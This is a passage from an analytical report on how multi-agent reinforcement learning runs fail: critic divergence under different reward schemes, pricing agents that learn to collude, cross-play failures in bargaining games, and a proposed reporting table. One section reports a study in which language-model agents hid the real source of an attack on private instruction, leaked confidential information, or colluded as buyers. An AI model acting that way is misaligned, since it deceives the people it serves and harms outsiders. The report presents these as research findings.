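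The timing is hard to reconcile with an error that builds up gradually. An Apache episode lasts 60 steps, so the log has entries at steps 60 and 120. The first entry was finite, so the values overflowed within the next 60 steps. If the critic updates once per step, a value of 1,000 would have to grow nearly fourfold with every update to pass the 32-bit limit. A learning rate 100 times lower should have delayed the overflow, yet the failure appeared at the same log entry.

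A calculation that returns infinity or NaN at the first update would fit better, because multiplying the result by a smaller learning rate doesn't make it finite. Possible causes include overflow in 16-bit arithmetic and division by zero while the buffer holds too little data. MASAC also uses 16-bit arithmetic and trains in Apache without diverging, which is some evidence against overflow.

MASAC's success is weaker evidence about the algorithms themselves than it looks. Pant and Yu write that none of the 13 algorithms outside this family diverged in Apache, but the short experiment included none of them. These results therefore don't show whether MASAC would diverge after such an early first update.

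### The puzzle of cooperative reward

The first update also doesn't easily explain why every cooperative run diverged when most private-reward runs didn't. Before that update, agents with the same seed behave identically under every reward, so their buffers contain the same states and actions. Since cooperative reward is the average payoff, at least one agent's private reward, averaged over the buffer, must be as large as the cooperative one. If a reward that large broke a critic in the cooperative run, it should also break that agent's critic under private reward, and one broken agent is enough to ruin the run.

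The main runs may have diverged later than step 300, after the agents under cooperative reward had learned to contribute more and so raised their payoffs. The program may also add the payoffs instead of averaging them. Pant and Yu hint at this by saying that combining six agents' payoffs under cooperative reward produces larger numbers, which averaging wouldn't do. Or it may matter that all six critics are learning to predict the same quantity.

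The finite fraction should help identify the cause. If a million-step run diverged at step 300, its finite fraction would be close to zero. Pant and Yu have already recorded the fractions, so checking this requires no new training.

At step 60, the returns for each seed were bit-for-bit identical across all 27 combinations of algorithm, reward and learning rate. Pant and Yu take this as confirmation that no update had yet affected the agents. That explains why the actions were the same, but not why the returns were, since the same actions should produce larger rewards under integrated reward.

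Either the log contains payoffs instead of the rewards used for training, or the reward setting never took effect and all 135 runs trained on the same reward. In the second case, the runs would provide no evidence for the finding that the reward made no difference. Printing a few rewards from the replay buffer under each configuration would show which explanation is correct.

Pant and Yu's report is inconsistent about how much the experiment established. In the chapter on failure modes, they write that the cause of the reward dependence is "not isolated by the current experimental design" and list partners' payoffs, reward variance and reward size as possible causes. But in the earlier chapter, they had ruled out partners' payoffs and reward size as immediate causes. The later statement is better supported.

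### Tests that could separate the causes

For a follow-up paper that was in preparation in May 2026, Pant and Yu plan to vary reward size separately, remove the interdependence weights at different times and record the size of the gradients. The code is public, so other researchers can run these experiments without waiting for the paper.

The first task is to explain the short runs. Each row below starts from a run that diverges at step 120 and makes one change:

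| Change | What it would suggest if the run stays finite |
|---|---|
| Use 32-bit numbers throughout | The 16-bit format overflowed |
| Divide every reward by 1,000 | The rewards were too large |
| Make the first update at step 300, then at step 10,000 | The buffer held too little data |
| Set the actor and critic learning rates to zero | The failure depended on changes to the weights |

The last test is mainly useful if the run still breaks. Infinity times zero is NaN, so an infinite gradient can turn the weights into NaN even at a learning rate of zero. The researcher can then stop testing learning rates and look for a faulty calculation.

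Most of these tests take very little time. Pant and Yu report speeds of 2 to 8 steps per second for the diverged Apache runs. At that rate, 1,000 steps take about two to eight minutes, and the original failure appears well before step 1,000.

The second task is to find a setting at which integrated-reward runs break down and private-reward runs don't. The scale-matched control described earlier can show whether the reward's size or the partners' payoffs cause the difference only at such a setting. The researcher should also vary the timing of the first update under all three rewards, because its effect may depend on the reward. If private-reward runs recover with a first update at step 300 and integrated-reward runs recover only with one at step 10,000, neither the reward nor the timing alone would explain the result.

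### MASAC diverges late

In the collective-action environments, 14 of 140 MASAC runs diverged, and this looks like a different problem. Pant and Yu report that the failures began on average 83.1 percent of the way through training, or about step 831,000 in a million-step run. That is late enough for an error to have built up gradually.

They attribute the failures to reward size because, before the first NaN, the unstable runs had returns 5.31 times as high as those of the stable runs. This comparison is weak evidence, because the two groups may differ in other ways. ISAC's return in CoalitionFormation is 4.7 times its return in TeamProduction, so a ratio near 5 could reflect which environments the unstable runs came from. If the stable group also includes private and cooperative runs, part of the ratio may come from differences in the units of the returns.

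MASAC converged on Apache, which has the largest rewards in the group. Large rewards may still contribute to the breakdown, but they evidently aren't enough to cause it on their own.

Pant and Yu also trained MASAC 30 times in the two-agent extension of the Samsung-Sony environment. They saw the same runaway growth but no NaNs, and they attribute the lack of NaNs to the small number of agents. That environment also has different payoffs and an extra action, so the number of agents isn't the only difference.

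A better comparison would use stable and unstable runs from the same environment under the same reward. If value estimates rise well above the returns before the NaNs appear, the critic is probably training on its own overestimates. If the estimates and returns rise together, the agents may simply have learned to earn more, and the larger values may have triggered a problem outside the critic. Rescaling the reward in one of the failing runs would test whether its size contributes to the failure.

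### IPPO takes nothing

When IPPO collapses in the same extended environment, every value stays finite. Pant and Yu tried exploration bonuses of 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20, and at all four, most runs ended with the agents taking none of the joint value.

The payoff formula can show whether the agents have a reason to take nothing. Let $p_i$, between 0 and 1, be how hard agent $i$ tries to take joint value for itself, $g$ the joint value, $\alpha_i$ the agent's share of it, $\eta$ the rate at which taking pays, and $\beta$ the rate at which taking shrinks what is shared. With two agents, raising $p_i$ from 0 to 1 changes agent $i$'s payoff by

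$$g\left(\eta - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_i\beta\right)$$

In the tested case, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$. If the share is at most 1, the agent gains at least 0.35g. Even after subtracting the partner's loss, weighted by 0.86 (the highest Samsung-Sony weight), it gains at least 0.22g. Taking nothing is therefore the worst choice under this formula, so its incentives can't explain the collapse.

The joint value is zero if either agent contributes nothing, so taking a share of it earns nothing. IPPO may have stopped contributing first and then had no reward from which to learn to take. A researcher could test this by fixing both contributions at a positive level and training only the appropriation choice. If IPPO then learns to take, the problem began with the contributions.

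The formula may leave out a benefit of restraint, such as greater trust. ISAC settled at about 0.42 when $\eta$ was 0.4 and $\beta$ was 0.3, although taking everything is better under the formula there too. Still, ISAC learned to take something, so IPPO's complete restraint is probably a failure of learning.

### Remedies

A repair works only if it addresses the cause, and the causes here are still uncertain. Pant and Yu leave methods for recovering the diverged algorithms to later work. Their experiments nevertheless provide some evidence about four possible remedies in Apache:

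| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Result in Apache |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the critic's learning rate | Overshooting | All 90 runs at the two lower rates diverged |
| Use the lower of two critics' estimates (MATD3) | Overrated actions | Every integrated and cooperative run diverged |
| Delay the first update | Too little data in the buffer | Most private-reward runs survived, but other settings also changed; integrated and cooperative runs still diverged |
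| Switch to MASAC or ISAC | Deterministic actors, among other differences | Both converged under all three rewards |

Switching algorithms is the best-supported workaround for someone who just needs a trained policy in Apache. It doesn't identify the cause of the breakdown, because the algorithms differ in more than their actors, and MASAC sometimes diverges late even with a randomized policy.

Normalization addresses reward size. *The Extended PyMARL Codebase for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes reward standardization as an option in EPyMARL, a public code library for multi-agent learning. Standardization usually means subtracting the average reward and dividing by the spread. It is an obvious remedy to test, but its inclusion in EPyMARL isn't evidence that it would prevent the Apache divergence.

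Dividing Samsung's integrated reward by a constant after the payoffs are mixed leaves its incentives unchanged, but dividing each company's payoff by its own spread before mixing can change them. If Samsung's payoff has a spread of 10 and Sony's a spread of 2, dividing first makes Sony's payoff count five times as much relative to Samsung's, so a weight of 0.64 acts like 3.2. The run might then stay finite because the incentives changed. Subtracting the average can also change the incentives, for the reason given earlier about adding a constant.

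Value normalization avoids both problems by leaving the reward unchanged. The critic learns to predict a rescaled return, and the program converts the prediction back to the original units where necessary. This helps if the critic learns poorly from large targets, but the converted value can still overflow in a 16-bit calculation.

Gradient clipping limits the size of each update, so it could prevent the overshooting in the two-weight example. But it can't fix a gradient that is already infinite, because the usual method then multiplies the gradient by a scaling factor of zero, which gives NaN.

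In the one-weight example, clipping would make the error grow by a fixed amount per update instead of by 8 percent. The weight wouldn't overflow within any realistic training time, but the estimate would still get worse, and an actor that relied on it could learn a bad policy. The failure would no longer count as numerical divergence, so anyone testing a remedy has to check the agents' payoffs and behaviour as well as the number of NaNs.

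Stopping a run at its first NaN doesn't fix the failure, but it saves a lot of computing time. Pant and Yu report that the diverged Apache runs took between 29 and 113 hours each, so the 82 diverged runs took at least 2,378 hours in total. If they broke at step 300, almost all of that time was wasted.

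## Using failure modes in robustness studies

A robustness study tests whether a result survives a change in conditions. The researcher adds noise to the agents' observations, disturbs their actions, alters their rewards or gives them new partners, and then compares the scores. The simplest measure is the share of the original score that remains:

$$\text{Retained share} = \frac{R_{\text{changed}}}{R_{\text{original}}}$$

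If agents earn an average reward of 100 normally and 80 with noisy observations, they retain 80 percent of their reward. Different failures can produce the same average. Counting failure modes can distinguish them, provided that the researcher tests the trained agents and records more than the score.

### Marks for diverged and unfinished runs

Coopetition-Gym changes the reward. In their ranking tables, Pant and Yu mark diverged results with × and results they had no time to finish with †, and they leave both out of the averages.

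The × marks show when an algorithm fails under one reward but not another. Pant and Yu point out that in the Apache environment, MADDPG, MATD3 and M3DDPG would have appeared as failed implementations in a benchmark with only integrated reward, but as mostly stable in one with only private reward.

A × mark alone doesn't show whether three runs or thirteen diverged, and it covers only numerical divergence. MASAC's three runs with negative returns in the negotiation environment get no mark, so they enter the average as ordinary scores.

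For results marked †, the tables use only the seven baseline seeds, so neighbouring averages can come from different numbers of runs. An unfinished run isn't evidence that the algorithm would have stayed finite. MASAC's divergences began on average 83 percent of the way through training, so a run that stops at 80 percent could still have diverged. Recording the last completed step lets readers count such a run as "finite up to step 800,000" instead of as a success or a failure.

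### What the exploitation audit tests

Pant and Yu's audit changes the agents' actions. In the test described earlier, one agent halves its contribution. Other tests vary when an agent defects. All agents contribute half their endowment by default, and one of them either stops abruptly at one of nine points between 50 and 99 percent of the way through the episode, tapers off its contribution over the last fifth, or defects throughout, only early on, or only on the last step. A test counts as exploitative if the defector gains and its partners lose.

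None of the 504 tests with an abrupt switch was exploitative. Tapering off was exploitative in 6 of the 20 environments, but the gains were only 0.004 to 0.41 percent of the baseline return. However, nine switching points, 20 environments and three seeds make 540 tests, not 504, and an appendix describes the six cases as pairs of environment and seed, which would make them 6 of 60, not 6 of 20.

Pant and Yu write that trained policies do not exploit these switching points. The audit can't show this, because here too the program supplies the actions. The results therefore describe the environment, not the trained agents. For the same reason, the halving test's 1,056 experiments, which cover 18 policies, contain at most 60 different sets of results, one for each pair of environment and seed.

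The audit also tests only a few ways of defecting. In the platform's basic payoff formula, an agent with an endowment of 100 earns 128.6 from its own contribution of 50, before any joint bonus. It would earn 140.9 by contributing 19, but only 100 by contributing nothing. If "defection" means contributing nothing, an abrupt switch lowers the defector's payoff by 28.6 per step. An agent that tapers off evenly from 50 to zero averages 135.2 on the way down. This could explain why tapering off was sometimes profitable when an abrupt switch never was, although Pant and Yu attribute the small gains to detection thresholds in the sanctions. Switching abruptly to 19 would be a harder test.

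The result may also depend on which reward the audit measures. If it measures integrated reward, a partner's loss counts against the defector, so a test could count as harmless even though the defector's base payoff rose and its partner's fell.

In the five collective-action environments, ISAC earned 0.62 to 1.29 percent more than the best fixed contributions. Pant and Yu cite the audit's 504 tests to rule out well-timed exploitation as the reason, but those tests did not include ISAC's learned policies. ISAC's recorded actions would be the relevant evidence.

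A researcher can test trained agents by loading a saved group, replacing one member with a defector and letting the others respond. A more demanding test is to train a new agent against the saved partners and check whether it pushes them below the payoff they could guarantee themselves. Repeating this for groups trained under each reward would show whether the reward makes agents easier to exploit. It may, because in the worked prisoner's dilemma an agent with an interdependence weight of 0.5 does better to keep cooperating with a defector.

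### Sellers that collude or break down

A change in timing can produce a new failure even when the reward rule stays the same. Murthy and Pandey (2026), in *Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing*, trained two competing sellers to set prices between 0 and 2. The sellers have no costs, and the demand for seller $i$ is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(1-p_i)/0.25}}{1 + e^{(1-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(1-p_2)/0.25}}$$

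where $p_i$ is its price. If each seller's price is a best reply to the other's, both charge about 0.473. If they maximize their joint profit, as a monopolist would, both charge about 0.925. The collusion index measures where the average price $\bar p$ falls between these two:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar p - 0.473}{0.925 - 0.473}$$

An index of 0 means competitive pricing, and 1 means the monopoly price. In the classification proposed earlier, collusion counts as harm to outsiders, because the sellers gain by charging their customers more.

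Both sellers learn by DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG is based on. In every condition, each trains on a private reward, its own profit. Murthy and Pandey varied when the sellers can change their prices and how long each takes to see the other's price. They used five seeds per condition and averaged prices over the last 40 of 300 episodes.

| Timing of price changes | Delay in seeing the rival's price | Average price | Collusion index |
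|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers together | None | 0.785 | 0.69 ± 0.11 |
| Each at random times | None | 0.635 | 0.36 ± 0.08 |
| Each at random times | 0.5 | 0.619 | 0.32 ± 0.09 |
| Each at random times | 1 | 0.599 | 0.28 ± 0.09 |
| Each at random times | 2 | 0.609 | 0.30 ± 0.10 |

Random timing alone cuts the index by 48 percent, and adding a delay of 1 brings the total reduction to 59 percent. Murthy and Pandey suggest that collusion depends on each seller promptly seeing and answering the other's price rises, which is harder when sellers act at different times and on old information.

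The comparison changes the number of decisions as well as the timing, because sellers that act together set prices twice per unit of time and the others only once on average. In separate runs with random timing and two price changes per unit of time, the index was between 0.21 and 0.40 depending on the delay, still far below 0.69. These runs used only three seeds per setting, but they suggest that the number of decisions doesn't explain most of the reduction.

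The evidence for an additional effect of delay is weaker. Murthy and Pandey test each condition only against the synchronous one, and the fall from 0.36 to 0.28 is no larger than the spread between seeds. The rebound at a delay of 2 is even smaller, and in the runs with two price changes per unit of time the index keeps falling instead.

A different failure appeared when sellers changed prices five times per unit of time, with a delay of 1. In two of five seeds, prices spiralled above the monopoly level. The other three seeds had an index of about 0.35. The average index across all five was 1.03, which would look like almost perfect collusion if reported alone, although no seed behaved that way.

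These figures imply an index of about 2.05 in the two failed seeds, or a price of about 1.40. If both sellers charge that much, each earns about 0.20 per unit of time, less than the 0.22 it would earn under competition. This pricing therefore harms the sellers as well as their customers, and market rules against collusion wouldn't fix it. Murthy and Pandey call this critic divergence and leave the condition out of their comparisons. The prices remain finite, so it isn't necessarily numerical divergence in the sense used here.

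The proposed trigger is a rate of five or more price changes per unit of time. This is plausible, since none of the 35 runs in the other main conditions failed in this way. But in the separate runs at the same rate, only the setting with a delay of 1 was unstable. The other three settings, with three seeds each, were stable in all nine runs. The trigger may be a combination of rate and delay, or the instability may be rare enough that nine runs missed it.

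Murthy and Pandey blame rapid critic updates before the replay buffer holds enough varied data. The event rate also changes two other parts of training:

- The critic discounts its next estimate by $e^{-0.05\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the time between decisions. The average discount factor is about 0.95 at one decision per unit of time and 0.99 at five, so the critic relies more heavily on its own estimates.
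- Exploration noise shrinks with every step and reaches its minimum after about 11,500 steps. If each decision is a step, this takes 192 episodes at one decision per unit of time but only 38 at five.

Holding the discount and the exploration schedule fixed per unit of time would show whether either matters. Murthy and Pandey suggest twin critics or soft actor-critic as possible fixes. Soft actor-critic looks more promising, because in Apache both soft actor-critic methods converged, while MATD3 diverged despite its twin critics.

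### What the sellers' scores leave out

The delay in this experiment perturbs the sellers' observations. A delay of 1 lowers their average reward from 16.50 to 15.74, so they keep 95 percent of it. A test that reported only this score would show slight damage but not the lower prices that customers pay.

Murthy and Pandey also perturbed the rewards by cutting demand to 40 percent of normal for 10 of the 60 time units in an episode. The sellers' average reward fell to 14.56, which is 92.5 percent of what they earned without the cut. But losing 60 percent of demand for a sixth of the episode would reduce their reward by 10 percent even if they kept their prices the same. The lower reward is therefore no evidence that they behaved differently.

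Prices fell during the shock and stayed low for the rest of the episode, which Murthy and Pandey interpret as a breakdown of the signalling that sustains collusion. The lower demand gave the sellers no direct reason to cut prices, because multiplying demand by a constant doesn't change the most profitable price. Oddly, the average price was slightly higher with the shock (0.625) than without it (0.599), though the difference may be noise between seeds.

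### Partners from other training runs

Agents can also do well with the partners they trained with and badly with others. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) attributes some of these failures to bargaining problems, such as the earlier case of two friends who prefer different cafés. The paper uses two ordinary social dilemmas (the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game) and two bargaining problems.

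In one bargaining problem, two players repeatedly choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. The other problem is a version of the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. They can collect some coins only by moving onto them together. Always collecting coins together gives the highest total payoff but favours one player, so a fairer arrangement lets the other player sometimes take a coin alone without retaliation.

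Reasonable people could disagree about the best outcome in the concert game. Always choosing Bach gives the highest total payoff, 5. Always choosing Stravinsky is best for the worse-off player, who gets 2 instead of 1. Alternating gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which is the highest product of payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is best by all three standards, so two developers who prefer different standards would still train compatible agents.

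An earlier working draft by Stastny and colleagues reports cross-play in the concert game for LOLA and amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat), two algorithms known to cooperate in social dilemmas. An amTFT agent trains a cooperative policy to maximize a standard the designer chooses, and a second policy to punish partners that deviate from it. The draft uses two standards, the total payoff and the total with a penalty for inequality. It reports 40 training runs, and the LOLA cross-play figures come from 40 random pairings.

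| Pair of agents | Player 1 | Player 2 | How often they chose the same concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, same run | 2.69 | 1.34 | 90% |
| LOLA, different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 | 45% |
| amTFT, both trained on the total, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 | 100% |
| amTFT, both trained on the total, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 | 97% |
| amTFT, both with the inequality penalty, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
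| amTFT, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

The last column gives the share of matching choices, calculated from the payoffs. Player 1's payoff plus twice player 2's is 6 when they choose the same concert and 0 otherwise, so the share is the average of this sum divided by 6.

LOLA agents from different runs made matching choices slightly less often than two coin tosses would match. Stastny and colleagues explain that LOLA may learn strategies like tit-for-tat, which punish departures from a particular pattern of play, so two agents that learned different patterns punish each other. LOLA retains about half its total payoff with new partners, but that score alone doesn't show why the rest is lost. The actions show that the agents made incompatible choices, so helping them agree on a pattern is a more sensible repair than giving them a stronger reason to cooperate.

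In the amTFT results, agents trained on the total payoff cooperate with each other, and so do agents trained with the inequality penalty, but a mixed pair earns nothing. Training on the total payoff is equivalent to cooperative reward, apart from scale. Testing each reward separately would miss this failure, because it occurs when agents trained on different rewards are paired. A study of private, integrated and cooperative reward should therefore pair agents across configurations as well as within them. With one weight for integrated reward, this makes nine combinations if the two roles differ.

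Stastny and colleagues propose agents that can follow several standards and adapt to their partner. These agents cooperate more in the experiments, but a stubborn partner can exploit their flexibility. If one agent accepts either concert and the other insists on Bach, they go to Bach. Each agent can therefore gain by insisting on its favourite, and if both insist, they fail again. An agent that passes a cross-play test because it is flexible should also be tested with a stubborn partner.

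### Language-model agents with different principals

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* uses failure modes to study language-model agents that act for different people or organisations, called principals. Each agent has private documents, tools and instructions, and can communicate with the others only by message. The study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios and identifies 20 failure modes. These concern finding and delegating to other agents, keeping records consistent, checking claims, and acting properly for the principal.

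The scenarios differ in how far the principals' interests agree:

| Interests | Kinds of task | Scenarios | Examples of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Legal work, customer records, risk management, data requests | 374 | The lead agent never contacts a colleague that holds a needed document, or reports the document as unavailable |
| Mixed | Software releases, security incidents | 56 | An agent follows a private instruction to cover up the source of an attack after receiving evidence of the real source |
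| Opposed | Markets, contract negotiations | 58 | A buyer reveals its private spending policy to the seller, or buyers collude |

The study doesn't establish that agents fail differently depending on whether their interests are aligned or opposed, though its examples suggest that agents with aligned interests mainly fail to share information, while those with opposed interests share too much or break the rules. It limits its claims to which failures occur, not how often, and reports no counts of failure modes by type of interest. Each kind of task also appears under only one type of interest, so any difference might come from the task. Legal work alone accounts for 224 scenarios. Some failures are possible only in certain tasks, such as collusion between buyers, which requires a market.

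A better test would keep the documents, tools and task the same and change only the agents' private instructions, giving them shared goals in one version and opposing goals in another. For agents that follow instructions without further training, this is the closest equivalent to changing the reward configuration.

The study gives stronger evidence that scores miss important failures. In one dispute over a service contract, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the incident. In another set of negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements left unclaimed gains that both sides could have shared. A check for agreement alone would have passed them because the two sides' contracts matched.

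The same action can be right for one principal and wrong for another. Withholding information is part of a negotiator's job, but a compliance agent fails if it withholds information to hide a problem. To label an action a failure, researchers therefore need to know whom the agent serves, which they can't tell from the record of its actions alone.

The DDPG sellers in the pricing experiment learned to collude without any instruction, but none of the language models did. When their instructions encouraged collusion, some language models colluded in almost every market and others consistently refused. A mitigation that works for one kind of agent may therefore do nothing for the other, even though both failures are called collusion.

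Much of the labelling in this study was automated, with people checking the most consequential labels, so the study may have missed some failures. Most models also ran in their developer's own software, which makes it hard to separate the model's effects from the software's.

### Use outside Coopetition-Gym

The pricing study and the study of agents with different principals were both published after Coopetition-Gym's technical report, but neither uses Pant and Yu's three categories. The pricing study keeps the reward rule fixed, and the other doesn't train its agents on a reward. The bargaining experiments vary what agents maximize, but they predate the categories by five years. Pant and Yu leave extending their taxonomy to other algorithms and environments for later work.

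These studies therefore provide no independent test of the categories. They are too few to show how widely other researchers have used taxonomies that depend on the reward. Their lists of failures are also hard to combine, because one study counts diverged seeds, another reports average payoffs in cross-play, and the third describes failures without giving rates.

### A reporting template

A common table format would make such results easier to compare. The example below covers M3DDPG in the Apache environment, with seeds 99 to 111 under each reward. It uses the labels proposed earlier, and the brackets contain exact 95 percent confidence intervals for the failure rate.

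| Primary label | Private | Integrated | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical divergence | 3 of 13 (5–54%) | 13 of 13 (75–100%) | 13 of 13 (75–100%) |
| Unsettled behaviour | Not assessed | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Exploitation | Not assessed | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Incompatible choices, mutual defection or poor equilibrium | Not assessed | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Harm to outsiders or failure with new partners | Not assessed | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
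| Finite, but not yet classified | 10 of 13 (46–95%) | 0 of 13 (0–25%) | 0 of 13 (0–25%) |
| Unfinished | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

"Not assessed" means that the published results don't show how agents behaved in the ten finite runs, so those runs could contain any of the other failures. The zeros under integrated and cooperative reward appear because a diverged run gets divergence as its primary label, even if it failed in another way first. A column for secondary labels would show any earlier failures.

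The table also needs a note that all three private-reward divergences came from seeds 106 to 108, because the intervals assume that every run has the same chance of failing.

Below the table, the researcher should state the number of agents, the training length, the algorithm's settings, the minimum for a breakdown and the units of the scores. The minimum matters because the ten finite runs ended with returns averaging about 213,000, while the best fixed contributions earn 5,484,826 under integrated reward. Even if integrated reward inflated the second figure sevenfold, which seems to be roughly the most the published formulas allow with six agents, the finite runs would average only about 27 percent of the corrected figure.

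If the minimum were half the payoff from the best fixed contributions, M3DDPG would break down in all 13 runs under every reward. Under integrated and cooperative reward, every run would diverge. Under private reward, three would diverge and ten would end with finite but poor payoffs. The reward would then change how the algorithm fails but not how often. However, the ten runs may just have needed more training, since MADDPG's average return in the same environment tripled between 600,000 and a million steps. Classifying them would require the agents' recorded actions and payoffs, and continuing training from the same saved policies would show whether they were still improving.
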